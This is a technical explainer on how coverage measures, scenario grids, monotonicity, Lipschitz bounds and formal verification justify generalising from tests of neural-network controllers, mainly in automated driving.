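Software coverage criteria count statements, decisions and conditions. A trained network has few of these, so researchers count other things, such as the neurons a test activates or the traffic situations a test set includes. Li and colleagues stated in 2024 that such a measure must ensure that a system scores about the same on any two test sets with equal coverage. Otherwise, the coverage figure is poor evidence about untested cases.

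### Why running every line is not enough

The program that runs a neural network is short. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results, applies a simple function to the sum and repeats this for the next layer. The network's behavior depends on the weights, which come from training and which the program reads from a file.

Consider an invented network of three neurons that decides when a car should brake for a stationary obstacle. Its inputs are the speed x, in units of 10 m/s, and the distance y to the obstacle, in units of 10 m:

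n₁ = max(0, x)

n₂ = max(0, x − 1)

n₃ = max(0, n₁ + 2n₂ − y)

The car brakes if n₃ is greater than zero. At a deceleration of 5 m/s², the braking distance in these units is x². The network approximates this curve with two straight lines, which leave enough distance to stop from speeds up to 20 m/s. From 15 m/s, for example, the car needs 22.5 m to stop and starts to brake 25 m from the obstacle. From 30 m/s, it needs 90 m but starts to brake at 70 m, so it hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s.

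Any input runs all three lines, so a single test achieves full statement coverage. If training had produced a weight of 1 instead of 2 for n₂, a car travelling at 15 m/s would not brake until it was 20 m from the obstacle, and would hit it at 5 m/s. This change in weight would not alter the program's code or its statement coverage.

### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes it as a variant of statement coverage. With a threshold of zero, three tests of the braking network give these results:

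| Speed and distance | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | Active neurons | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s, 50 m | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 3 | right not to brake yet |
| 15 m/s, 24 m | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3 of 3 | right to brake |
| 30 m/s, 80 m | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 of 3 | wrong not to brake |

The test at 15 m/s achieves 100% neuron coverage by itself. Adding the test at 30 m/s leaves coverage unchanged but lowers the pass rate from 100% to 50%, so neuron coverage does not meet Li and colleagues' requirement even in this small network. Coverage also depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.25, n₃ no longer counts as active at 15 m/s, and that test covers only two thirds of the neurons.

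In larger networks, the same coverage percentage can reflect very different amounts of testing. In the *DeepXplore* experiments, a standard set of 10,000 handwritten-digit test images covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, while the test set for a malware detector covered 100%. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs achieved nearly full coverage, and reports unusual behaviour that appeared only when testing continued past that point.

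### Finer measures

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the many proposed refinements of neuron coverage. One divides each neuron's output range into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Others count the neurons whose outputs the tests push outside the expected range.

Suppose the braking network's training data included speeds only up to 20 m/s, so that n₁ never exceeded 2 and n₂ never exceeded 1. The test at 30 m/s pushes both neurons above these limits. A tester who counts such cases would see coverage rise from zero to two thirds and have a reason to keep the test. However, a test at 21 m/s with the obstacle 60 m away raises coverage just as much. The car needs only 44.1 m to stop from that speed, so not braking yet is correct, and the test passes.

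Surprise adequacy distinguishes these two tests by measuring how far the neurons' outputs in each test are from their outputs on the training data. If n₁ and n₂ are the coordinates of a point, the nearest training point to both tests is (2, 1), which corresponds to 20 m/s. The test at 21 m/s is 0.14 away from it and the test at 30 m/s is 1.41 away. Because these distances have no natural maximum, the tester has to choose an upper limit, as well as the number of intervals into which to divide the range below it. Surprise coverage is the share of these intervals that contain at least one test, so it is higher when the tests include a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

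Youcheng Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC to networks in 2018. In one version, the tester looks for a change of input that switches one neuron on or off, switches no other neuron in its layer, and switches a neuron in the next layer. With the obstacle 10 m away, changing the speed from 8 to 12 m/s does this for n₂ and n₃. But n₁, which stays on, rises from 0.8 to 1.2, and this rise alone would have switched on n₃. In ordinary MC/DC, the other conditions keep the same values, so a pair of tests proves that one condition has an independent effect. A pair of tests on a network proves much less, because neurons that stay on can still change their output. There are also many pairs of neurons to test, since two neighbouring layers of 1,000 neurons each have a million.

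### Does neuron coverage lead to better tests?

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues took existing algorithms that make small changes to an input until the network gets it wrong, and added a term that rewards more varied neuron activity. They judged the resulting test sets by the number of faults found, how natural the inputs looked and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the possible classes. Higher neuron coverage was associated with fewer faults found, less natural inputs and a less even spread of answers.

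This is good evidence against generating tests to raise neuron coverage. It is weaker evidence against using neuron coverage to look for gaps in tests that engineers collected for other reasons, because Harel-Canada and colleagues generated their inputs to raise coverage. The same distinction applies to code coverage.

Some researchers still defend the original idea. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) argues that running more of a program's statements makes a tester more likely to find faults, and applies the same reasoning to neurons. The analogy is weak because a statement usually does one thing, such as computing a distance, whereas a neuron contributes to many decisions. A neuron that helps the network recognize a lorry may also contribute to an error on a bridge, and a test that activates the neuron with a lorry does not check for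 that error.

### A replacement that depends on the order of the tests

Yuan and colleagues (2023) accepted that the existing measures had serious flaws. They drew up eight requirements for a better one, including that it should need no threshold and should take account of how neurons vary together. Their own measure, Neural Coverage (NLC), is

NLC = Σₗ (1/mₗ²) Σᵢⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|,

where mₗ is the number of neurons in layer l, and cov is the covariance of two neurons' outputs over the test set, or the variance if i and j are the same neuron. More varied activity gives a higher value.

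Kim and colleagues object that adding tests can lower this value. If a neuron outputs 10 and −10 on two tests, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the larger test set exercises everything the smaller one did. Yuan and colleagues had avoided this by ignoring any test that would lower the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. It is 62.5 if the tests with outputs of 5 and −5 come first, because all four count, but 100 if they come last, because they are ignored.

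To see whether this matters in practice, Kim and colleagues computed NLC for three image-recognition networks on two sets of images, shuffling each set 20 times. The gap between the highest and lowest values was 0.8% to 4.2% of the highest on the simpler set, CIFAR-10, and 7.5% to 10.4% on the more complex ImageNet. Differences of this size make it harder to compare two similar test sets, but would not hide a large improvement. A more serious problem is that the last layer contributed over 89% of the total in every network, so NLC reflects little of what happens in the other layers. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

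Kim and colleagues also question the evidence for NLC. Yuan and colleagues decided in advance which test sets were better, then checked whether each measure ranked them that way. For example, they expected a standard set of 10,000 images to score higher than 1,000 of those images with small changes that did not affect the network's answers. Kim and colleagues tested a similar assumption with 101 faulty versions of networks. The standard images detected 44 of them and the altered images detected 46. The margin is narrow, and Kim and colleagues describe altering the original test set rather than a tenth of it, so the result casts doubt on the assumed ranking but does not show that the opposite ranking is right.

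The dispute in 2026 is therefore about which measure to use and how to judge it. Kim and colleagues want measures that divide the possible outputs into fixed regions, so that adding a test can never lower coverage. They also want researchers to judge measures by the faults they help to find, though no comprehensive collection of real network faults exists yet. They mention another method that ignores the neurons and measures how many combinations of input features the tests contain. This measure has correlated strongly with fault detection. Most coverage measures for driving systems likewise describe the traffic instead of the network.

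### Roads and situations

Li and colleagues divide a driving scenario into a static part, such as the road layout and traffic pattern, and a dynamic part, which includes other vehicles' speeds and movements. Random routes cover rare layouts poorly. Carla's ten built-in maps contain only two roundabouts, so a test set could include thousands of routes and hardly any roundabouts. Testers can instead extract typical layouts from maps, accident reports and dashcam videos, or build them from a short list of basic elements.

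Li and colleagues (2024) treat routes as combinations of three basic elements, namely a stretch of road, a merge and a crossing. They argue that a vehicle that drives safely through each element will drive safely along any route made from them. This makes a very large set of routes manageable, but it relies on the assumption that the vehicle's behaviour at a junction doesn't depend on what happened earlier on the route. A driving system that carries memory from one junction to the next may not meet that assumption.

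A situation coverage grid lists combinations of conditions and records which ones the tests include. *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for an autonomous ship. Two types of vessel may each be absent, sparse or dense, and the time to the nearest collision may be short or long, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 situations. One of the 18 can't occur, because a collision can't be imminent if there are no other vessels. Full coverage is impossible until testers remove such situations from the grid.

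Vázquez and colleagues also estimate the probability of moving from each situation to every other one or to a failure, whereas ordinary grids record that a ship was in dense traffic but not how it got there. A computer checks the resulting model against limits on the probability of failure and adapts the controller to block the most dangerous situations. The adapted controller met the limits in 14 of 20 simulated disturbances. The limits were lenient, allowing a failure probability of up to 95% or 99% within the next 50 situations, so the experiment demonstrates the method without showing that the ship is safe.

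Industry has no agreed way to decide how much coverage is enough. Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, worked with 21 practitioners at a car maker. Five of them rated a list of open questions, and the completeness of testing for end-to-end driving systems was one of the two rated highest. Song and colleagues selected 17 relevant papers from 1,389 search results. Sixteen were about generating critical scenarios, and only one addressed completeness. That paper's method collects recordings of manoeuvres such as lane changes, learns how their parameters vary together and generates plausible variations. The practitioners found this useful but still did not know what coverage to aim for, what level was achievable, how to measure it or how it related to safety. The study involved a single company, and its search covered only end-to-end systems, so it may have missed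 relevant work on other kinds of system.

### Testing every pair

Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests by covering every combination of a few factors at a time. Suppose that testers vary the weather, the light and the type of road user that crosses in front of the car, with two values each. There are eight combinations, but four tests include every pair of values:

| Test | Weather | Light | Road user |
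|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dry | day | car |
| 2 | dry | night | cyclist |
| 3 | rain | day | cyclist |
| 4 | rain | night | car |

If the driving system fails whenever it rains at night, test 4 will reveal the failure. If it fails only when a cyclist crosses on a rainy night, all four tests pass, because none combines those three values.

The number of tests needed grows quickly with the size of the combinations covered. With ten values per factor, testers need at least 100 tests to cover every pair, 1,000 to cover every triple and 10,000 to cover every group of four. There is some evidence that covering small groups is enough for conventional software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined failures in systems such as medical devices and a web browser, and found none that required more than six factors. Programmers rarely write a rule with more conditions than that. A trained network combines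 all its inputs at once, so there is no similar reason to expect its failures to depend on only a few of them.

Pairwise testing also assumes that testers chose the right values for each factor. If the car fails only in drizzle, tests in dry weather and heavy rain will miss the fault, however many factors they combine.

### An exhaustive test of a stunt manoeuvre

Testers can rarely check how much a coverage method misses, because they don't know the results of the tests they left out. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) ran a complete grid of tests in the Carla simulator, then compared the results with those of a search that used fewer tests.

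The manoeuvre was a J-turn, in which a car travelling in reverse spins through 180° and continues forwards. The controller, G-Maneuver, follows a fixed sequence of commands that language-model agents had tuned through repeated simulated attempts. It had succeeded 90.11% of the time on dry asphalt from a single starting condition. The grid varied six factors:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Weather | clear, cloudy, fog, rain |
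| Wait before the manoeuvre | 0.5, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 s |
| Reverse speed at which the car starts to turn | 6, 10, 14, 18 m/s |
| Change of heading at which it starts to counter-steer | 75°, 90°, 105° |
| Time of day | day, night |
| Simulated time after the manoeuvre | 0, 5, 10 s |

Chandra Shekar and colleagues accepted a trial if the car turned 180°, give or take 10°, and had almost stopped rotating and sliding during the last half second. Only 195 of the 1,152 trials (16.9%) met both conditions.

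The drop from 90.11% to 16.9% exaggerates how badly the controller copes with new conditions. The reverse speed and the change of heading are the controller's own settings, and much of the grid therefore tests versions of the controller that training did not choose. Six of the twelve combinations of these settings never succeeded, while the best succeeded in 54 of 96 trials. A quarter of those 96 trials used the 0.5-second wait, and no trial in the grid succeeded with that wait. Chandra Shekar and colleagues think the car was probably still settling on its suspension after the simulator placed it on the road. If so, part of the drop is an artefact of the simulation. Without the 0.5-second trials, the best combination succeeded in 54 of 72, or 75%.

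The settings also interact. Later counter-steering helps if the car starts to turn at 10 m/s but prevents success at 6 m/s, so a tester who varied one setting at a time could draw the wrong conclusion. With counter-steering at 105°, the car fails at both the lowest and the highest reverse speed but often succeeds at 10 m/s. A tester who tried only the two extremes could conclude that the manoeuvre never works with this setting.

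A pairwise set for this grid would need at least 16 tests. Since the overall acceptance rate is 16.9%, so few tests would probably show that the controller is unreliable across the grid. But most combinations of the two settings would have only one or two results, too few to show where the controller works.

### Searching for the boundary

The search looks for the boundary between accepted and rejected trials. It starts with the corners of the grid, where every factor except the weather has its lowest or highest value. If two points along a line have different results, it tests the point halfway between them and repeats this until it finds two neighbours that differ. It then tries points in the middle of the grid, and finally tests every neighbour of each accepted point. Chandra Shekar and colleagues ran the search on the recorded results, so they knew what it missed.

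The search tested 631 points, 54.8% of the grid, and found 181 of the 195 accepted points. It tried every value of every factor, so coverage measured by counting tested values was 100%. For boundary coverage, which counts only accepted points next to a rejected one, the search tested 92.8% of those points. This lower figure reflects the missed points, but testers can calculate it only if they already know the whole boundary, so in practice they would have had only the reassuring 100%.

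The 14 missed trials were safe cases in two small regions where all 68 points the search tested were failures. Missing them does little harm here, but if the controller had been safe almost everywhere, the search could have missed small regions of failure in the same way. Transfuser's crashes at 440 m came from such a region.

The result also depends on the pass criterion. The simulator's built-in score allowed an error of 25° and included the time after the manoeuvre. The best combination under this score was a reverse speed of 18 m/s and counter-steering at 105°, with a success rate of 54.2%. Under the stricter criterion this combination never succeeded, because the car typically turned only 158° during the manoeuvre and drifted the rest of the way afterwards.

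In two J-turns at about 6 m/s, a real car turned through 179.3° and 170.7°, which agrees with the simulation. But the simulated cars reached sideways accelerations of about 4.9 g, which no tyre can produce on asphalt, so the simulator's boundary may differ from a real car's, particularly at higher speeds.

### Counting the same case twice

The grid's 1,152 trials amount to 192 physical conditions, each tested six times, because the time of day and the simulated time after the manoeuvre made almost no difference to the acceptance rate. Chandra Shekar and colleagues included these two factors to check that the test setup did not affect the results. Testers who don't know which factors are irrelevant can overestimate how many distinct cases such a grid covers.

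Huai, Chen and colleagues present the test generator DoppelTest in *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software*. Every vehicle in a DoppelTest simulation runs the driving system under test, so the system must be at least partly responsible for any violation. But Li and colleagues found that the 52 accidents in DoppelTest's 330 scenarios came from only four distinct cases.

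The testers found four different problems, which is more useful than the accident rate. Counting all 52 accidents gives a rate of 16%. Removing the 48 repeats leaves four accidents in 282 scenarios, or 1.4%, but this rate is no more reliable, because the scenarios without accidents probably contain repeats too. Neither rate is an estimate of how often the system would crash on the road.

To remove repeats, testers must judge which differences matter. Li and colleagues counted the 48 as repeats because the objects that varied should have been irrelevant, but LMDrive's decision in the merging test changed when testers added an irrelevant vehicle. Testers who discard such variations before running them assume that the driving system ignores irrelevant objects, which they need to test.

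In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by grouping failures after running the tests. They tested Apollo's planner, which is conventional code and classifies each traffic situation as one of 14 scenes, such as following a lane or turning right at traffic lights. From the code, they extracted 80 possible transitions between scenes, including staying in the same one. They combined the transitions that the simulator's maps supported with 32 types of behaviour by other vehicles. The tool then varied these scenarios to look for collisions, cars that stopped moving and trips that did not reach their destination.

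In 20,635 tests, it found 520 instances of hazardous behaviour. Kim, Han and colleagues grouped these into 156 distinct cases and traced them to 15 root causes. They checked part of this analysis by changing the code for four of the causes, and the hazardous behaviour disappeared with no apparent side effects.

Code coverage is informative here because the planner is ordinary code. The tests ran 83.63% of its functions but achieved only 63.22% decision coverage. Some of the uncovered code may handle scenes that the testers could not simulate, such as parking, but engineers can at least use the results to look for untested rules. A coverage figure for an end-to-end network would not help them do this.

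### How approval and rating schemes choose tests

Regulators and rating organizations also must draw conclusions from a few tests. They can fix the test points, choose them from a range, or rely on the manufacturer's argument that the vehicle is safe. Most schemes combine these methods.

The US standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, mainly specifies test conditions as ranges. The road safety agency NHTSA issued it in 2024, and most new cars must comply from September 2029. A car must avoid hitting a stationary vehicle from any speed between 10 and 80 km/h without help from the driver. A car that stops from 80 km/h but not from 30 km/h violates the standard, so a test at 80 km/h alone would be enough only if a car that passed it were certain to stop from every lower speed in the range. For a vehicle ahead that brakes, the standard fixes the speed at 50 or 80 km/h but lets the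 tester choose the gap and the deceleration from a range. Manufacturers certify their own cars, so they are responsible for the whole range, although the agency can check only a few points.

Euro NCAP, which rates cars for consumers, has tested emergency braking by randomly checking manufacturers' predictions. The manufacturer predicts how the car will perform in each cell of a grid, where a cell is a combination of speed and sideways overlap with the vehicle ahead. Euro NCAP tests a random selection of cells and multiplies the predicted total score by the ratio of measured to predicted results in those cells. For example, if the predictions add up to 40 points and the tested cells earn 90% of their predicted points, the car gets 36. Because manufacturers don't know which cells Euro NCAP will choose, they can't tune a car for those alone. But the method estimates average performance, and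 a single dangerous cell may go untested or barely lower the score.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, calculates where a collision becomes unavoidable. It has applied since 2021, at first up to 60 km/h, and later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h. If a slower vehicle cuts in, holds its speed and has been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision exceeds

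v/(2 · 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v is the difference in speed. At a difference of 10 m/s, this is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 m. The formula allows 0.35 seconds before the car brakes at 6 m/s². It therefore works like Li and colleagues' hardest feasible test, by separating crashes that the car must prevent from those that it cannot. The organization that carries out the tests chooses the exact values, and assessors also examine the manufacturer's safety documentation.

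UN negotiators prepared a broader regulation on automated driving systems for a vote in June 2026. It relies much more on a safety case, which is the manufacturer's structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for its intended conditions. Assessors audit this argument and the company's safety management, check both with tests on tracks and public roads, and require the manufacturer to report on safety once vehicles are in service. No fixed list of tests could cover systems that drive in such different places, so the manufacturer has to justify its own choice of scenarios and coverage targets. The practitioners in Song and colleagues' study could not yet say what these should be.

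## Design and test methods that justify generalising from tests

A manufacturer can justify a small set of tests by designing the system so that those tests represent the conditions left untested. Control theorists have identified several kinds of system for which testing the extremes is enough. For other systems, engineers can limit how fast behaviour changes between tested conditions, let a simpler program override the learned one, or settle for a statistical estimate of the failure rate.

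### When the extremes are enough

Suppose that water flows into a tank at a rate u and drains from it into a second tank. In suitable units, the two levels change at the rates

x₁′ = u − x₁ and x₂′ = x₁ − x₂.

Suppose one copy of this system starts with at least as much water in each tank as another copy and receives at least as much inflow at every moment. Its levels never drop below the other's, because a level would first have to equal its counterpart, and at that moment it would drain at the same rate and fill at least as fast. One test with the highest starting levels and the greatest inflow therefore shows whether the tanks can ever overflow, even though the inflow can vary in infinitely many ways.

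*Monotone Control Systems* (Angeli and Sontag, 2003) defines a system as monotone if two ordered starting states, given inputs in the same order, always lead to later states in that order. Here, one state is above another if none of its quantities is lower. Engineers who know the system's equations can show that it is monotone under this ordering without solving them, by checking that no quantity's rate of change falls when another quantity or an input rises.

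This property is stricter than a driving system's monotone behaviour, which concerns only whether the system passes or fails. A monotone control system also passes and fails monotonically if the pass criterion respects the order. The tanks meet this condition because any level above an overflowing one also overflows.

Keeping a distance from another car does not meet the condition. The gap g changes at the rate g′ = w − v, where w is the speed of the car ahead and v is the ego vehicle's. A sensible controller accelerates more when the gap is larger, so a larger gap raises v, but a higher v reduces the gap. Reversing the order in which speeds are ranked removes the conflict from the gap equation but creates one in the speed equation. A car that starts farther back may approach faster and end up closer than one that started nearby.

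Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, list several naturally monotone systems, including models of traffic flow through road networks. They also give examples of controllers designed to make the whole system monotone, such as some that share the load in power grids.

Their own method looks for a barrier certificate, a function B that assigns a number to every state. B must be low in all starting states and high in all unsafe ones, and once it is below a certain limit it must stay there. For the tanks, B can be the higher of the two levels. If the inflow never exceeds 1 and both levels start at or below 1, neither can rise above 1, so tanks with a height of 1.1 never overflow.

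Alavi and colleagues prove that, if every state above an unsafe one is also unsafe, a monotone system is safe exactly when it has a certificate that rises with the state. Such a certificate is much easier to check because the tester only has to simulate one step in each cell of a grid, from the highest state with the largest disturbance. If the certificate's value is below the limit after that step, it would also be below the limit after a step from any other state in the cell.

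Alavi and colleagues trained a neural network to serve as B and used the simulator to check it. They certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. Under certain assumptions about the grid, the number of simulations grows only in proportion to the number of variables. The proof depends on the system being monotone, which engineers have to establish from physical laws or other knowledge of the system.

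### Two stable settings with an unstable average

Testing the ends of a range can fail when two quantities reinforce each other. Suppose that an adaptive controller can move gradually between two settings, which make the errors x and y change as follows:

| Setting | Rate of change of x | Rate of change of y | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −x + 4y | −y | [[−1, 4], [0, −1]] |
| Second | −x | 4x − y | [[−1, 0], [4, −1]] |
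| Average | −x + 2y | 2x − y | [[−1, 2], [2, −1]] |

In the first setting, y decays to zero regardless of x, and x then decays too. The second setting does the same with x and y exchanged. When the two settings are averaged, each error adds to the other. If x and y are equal, each grows at a rate equal to its current value, which multiplies both by about 148 in five units of time.

Engineers determine stability from a matrix's eigenvalues, which give the rates at which certain combinations of the errors grow or shrink. A system of this kind is stable if all its eigenvalues have negative real parts. Both end settings have only the eigenvalue −1, but their average has −3 and +1. For a mixture with a share α of the first setting, the eigenvalues are −1 ± 4√(α(1 − α)), so the controller is unstable for every α between about 0.07 and 0.93. A tester who checked only the two ends would approve a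 controller that is unstable over 87% of its range.

The right extreme to test depends on which combinations of cross-effect strengths can occur. If the two strengths are p and q, the larger eigenvalue is −1 + √(pq). When each can vary independently between 0 and 4, the worst case is p = q = 4, and a single test there would reveal the instability. This follows from a theorem in *Global Stabilization of a Class of Partially Known Positive Systems*. If a matrix has no negative entries off the diagonal, raising any entry cannot lower its largest eigenvalue. *Ergodicity, Output-Controllability, and Antithetic Integral Control of Uncertain Stochastic Reaction Networks* (2020) uses the theorem to determine stability across a range of reaction rates by checking the extremes of some of them.

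If p and q always add up to 4, as they do in the mixtures, that worst corner lies outside the range, and testing it can cause a false rejection. For example, if p and q always add up to 1.5, every mixture is stable, but the corner p = q = 1.5 is not.

Engineers can also look for a single function V = zᵀPz, where z is the list of errors, that shrinks in all the corner settings. *A Common Lyapunov Matrix Approach to the Exponential Stability* (2026) explains that V then shrinks in every mixture of those settings, even if the mixture changes over time. This is because V's rate of change in a mixture is the weighted average of its rates in the corners. No such function exists for the two settings in the table, since their average is unstable.

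Gurvits and Olshevsky's *On the NP-Hardness of Checking Matrix Polytope Stability and Continuous-Time Switching Stability* proves that deciding whether all mixtures of a set of matrices are stable is NP-hard if the number of matrices grows with their size. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no algorithm can decide every case in polynomial time. The problem is easier when the number of matrices is fixed.

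### Networks that are monotone by design

Engineers can make a neural network monotone by using only non-negative weights and neurons whose output never falls when their input rises. Raising any input then never lowers the network's output. If the output should fall as an input rises, as braking should with distance, they feed in the negative of that input. The three-neuron braking network described earlier meets this condition. It brakes at 15 m/s for an obstacle 24 m away, so it also brakes whenever the speed is at least 15 m/s and the obstacle is at most 24 m away.

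Another approach is to penalize the network during training whenever its output moves in the wrong direction. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) points out that such penalties don't guarantee a monotone network. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) describes a check after training. An optimization program searches for two ordered inputs whose outputs are in the wrong order, and if it proves that no such pair exists, the network is monotone.

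*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that the search is as hard as proving that small changes to an input never change a network's answer, a problem for which every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Building monotonicity into the weights avoids the search.

According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, monotone networks are in demand for credit scoring and insurance pricing, where regulators require that a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) reports that some monotone networks have memory, and mentions a patented design for credit risk. In these applications, it is obvious whether each input, such as the number of missed payments, should raise or lower the score.

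A camera image consists of millions of brightness values, and raising them may reveal a dark lorry at night but hide a white one against a bright sky, so braking should not always increase or always decrease with brightness. Engineers could make only the later part of a driving system monotone, where the inputs are estimated distances and speeds. But the perception program might still estimate a greater distance for a nearer lorry, which would make the monotone part brake less.

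Even with perfect perception, a monotone controller can produce non-monotone results in traffic. The merging controller discussed earlier goes whenever the arriving vehicle is more than 1.3 seconds away. This rule is monotone because a longer gap never changes the decision from going to waiting. The controller still crashes at distances between two at which it passes the test, because the rule lets it go too early.

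### How far one test reaches

A test can cover neighbouring cases even if the system isn't monotone, as long as the result can't change too quickly from one case to the next. Suppose testers scale every parameter of the test case to run from 0 to 1, record the smallest distance between the ego vehicle and any other vehicle during a test, and require that distance to be greater than zero. If the ego vehicle passes with a margin m, and the margin can change by no more than L per unit of distance in the scaled parameter space, then it also passes every case less than m/L away in that space.

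With m = 1 m and L = 20 m per unit, the radius is 0.05. If the speed parameter runs from 0 to 20 m/s, a test at 10 m/s covers every speed from 9 to 11 m/s. Ten tests, at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, cover the whole range of one parameter. Four parameters need 10⁴ tests, and ten need 10¹⁰. A plain grid with ten values per parameter has as many points but gives no evidence about the cases between them.

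These numbers assume that L applies when all parameters change at once by up to the stated amount. If L instead limits the change per unit of straight-line distance, the tests must be closer together, because the corners of a cell are farther from its centre than its sides are. A simple grid then needs 160,000 tests for four parameters and about 10¹⁵ for ten. In general, the number of regions to cover can grow as (L/m)ⁿ for n inputs (*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, 2017).

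The bound is only as good as L. Testers can estimate L by comparing neighbouring tests, but the steepest change may lie between two cases they never ran. A mathematical proof avoids this risk but often gives a much larger L. *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026) compares the two for changes to a network's own parameters, which matter when engineers update a controller after testing it:

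| Parameters in the network | Estimated L | Provable L | Radius with estimated L | Radius with provable L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 7.64 | 53.6 | 0.0629 | 0.0090 |
| 17,408 | 8.50 | 6,533 | 0.0238 | 0.00003 |

For the larger network, the provable radius is almost 800 times smaller than the estimated one. A guarantee can therefore be much more conservative than an estimate, although these figures don't carry over to traffic parameters.

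Engineers can also build networks with a known limit on L, which mathematicians call the Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reviews ten years of such designs and warns that a large margin is evidence of robustness only if L is known and small. Training also has to enlarge the margins, because if they are tiny, the guarantees for a network with a small L are correct but cover almost nothing.

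A limit on the network's L does not by itself limit differences over the whole drive, because each command changes what the car senses next, so a small difference can grow from step to step. If every control step can enlarge a difference by 10%, then 100 steps, which take ten seconds at ten steps per second, can enlarge it almost 14,000 times.

There may be no finite L at the point where a driving system switches from waiting to going first, because a tiny increase in the gap can change the outcome from a safe wait to a crash and make the margin jump. Testers can still use sensitivity bounds on each side of the switch, where the system keeps to one decision, but they have to find the switching point first.

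### What verification of learned controllers achieves

Formal verification tries to prove that a network meets a requirement for every input in a range. For all speeds from 14 to 16 m/s and distances from 15 to 18 m, the braking network's first neuron outputs between 1.4 and 1.6 in the network's units, and its second outputs between 0.4 and 0.6. The third neuron's output is at least 1.4 + 2 × 0.4 − 1.8 = 0.4. Because this output is always positive, one calculation proves that the car brakes in all of these infinitely many cases.

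This calculation is an open-loop result. It covers only the network's output and doesn't prove that the car stops in time. The car hits the obstacle in every one of these cases, because even from 14 m/s it needs 19.6 m to stop. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) distinguishes open-loop from closed-loop verification, where the network controls a moving system, such as a car that must keep a safe distance for some time. The annual competition concentrates on open-loop problems. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that closed-loop problems have their own category in another competition, ARCH-COMP.

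One of the standard open-loop problems is ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has only five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, so engineers can write down what the advice should be for a given range of inputs. Other problems involve image classifiers, which are usually required to give the same answer when a given image is slightly disturbed. Meeting that requirement doesn't show that the classifier will be right about a new image. To verify that a controller brakes for pedestrians, engineers would need a mathematical description of all images that show a pedestrian, which nobody has.

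The time needed to solve a problem also depends on the tool. In the results of *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), one tool solved a problem in 5 seconds and another took 134 seconds, while several other tools have no time listed for it.

For larger networks, exact calculation takes too long, so most tools compute a range that is certain to contain all possible outputs but may be wider than necessary. The excess grows with the network's depth and the size of the input range. If the computed range includes an unsafe output, the network may still be safe, so the tool has to split the input range into smaller ranges and try again.

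In *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026) make it easier to bound a network's outputs by building the network as the difference of two monotone ones, g and h. The output g − h can rise and fall, but it is never lower than g at the lowest inputs minus h at the highest, and never higher than g at the highest inputs minus h at the lowest. Evaluating g and h at these two extremes therefore bounds all outputs, however many inputs the network has.

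The tightness of the bounds depends on how the network divides its task. In one of their examples, the output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 as the input goes on to 2. There are many ways to write this as a difference of two monotone functions:

| g(x) | h(x) | Bounds on the output |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 · max(x − 1, 0) | −2 to 2 |
| min(x, 1) | max(x − 1, 0) | −1 to 1 |

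The true range is 0 to 1, but no choice of g and h can give bounds less than 2 apart. The bounds must be at least as wide as the output's total movement, and the output rises by 1 and falls by 1. Fingerhut and colleagues train networks to come as close as possible to this limit and get within 0.5% of it.

Their claim of no loss of accuracy is slightly generous. For a three-layer model of a pendulum, the share of variation that the network failed to explain rose from about 0.6% to 1.2%. Their examples are also small, such as a pendulum and a set of water tanks. Alavi and colleagues note that engineers can embed any dynamical system in a larger monotone one, but this does not always remove the need for special networks because the resulting bounds can be much wider than the true range, as the table shows.

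Verification can prove useful facts about controllers that take a few measured quantities as input, and about much larger systems with a favourable structure. It does not yet replace driving tests for a network that steers from camera images.

### Supervisors that overrule a learned controller

Engineers can add a supervisor to a learned controller instead of proving that the controller is safe. The supervisor is a simpler program that checks each command and replaces it if it is too dangerous. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (Chou, Sahin and colleagues, 2018) bases the check on a controlled invariant set, which is a set of safe states from which some command always keeps the system in the set under every permitted disturbance. The supervisor accepts every command certain to keep the system in the set and overrides all others.

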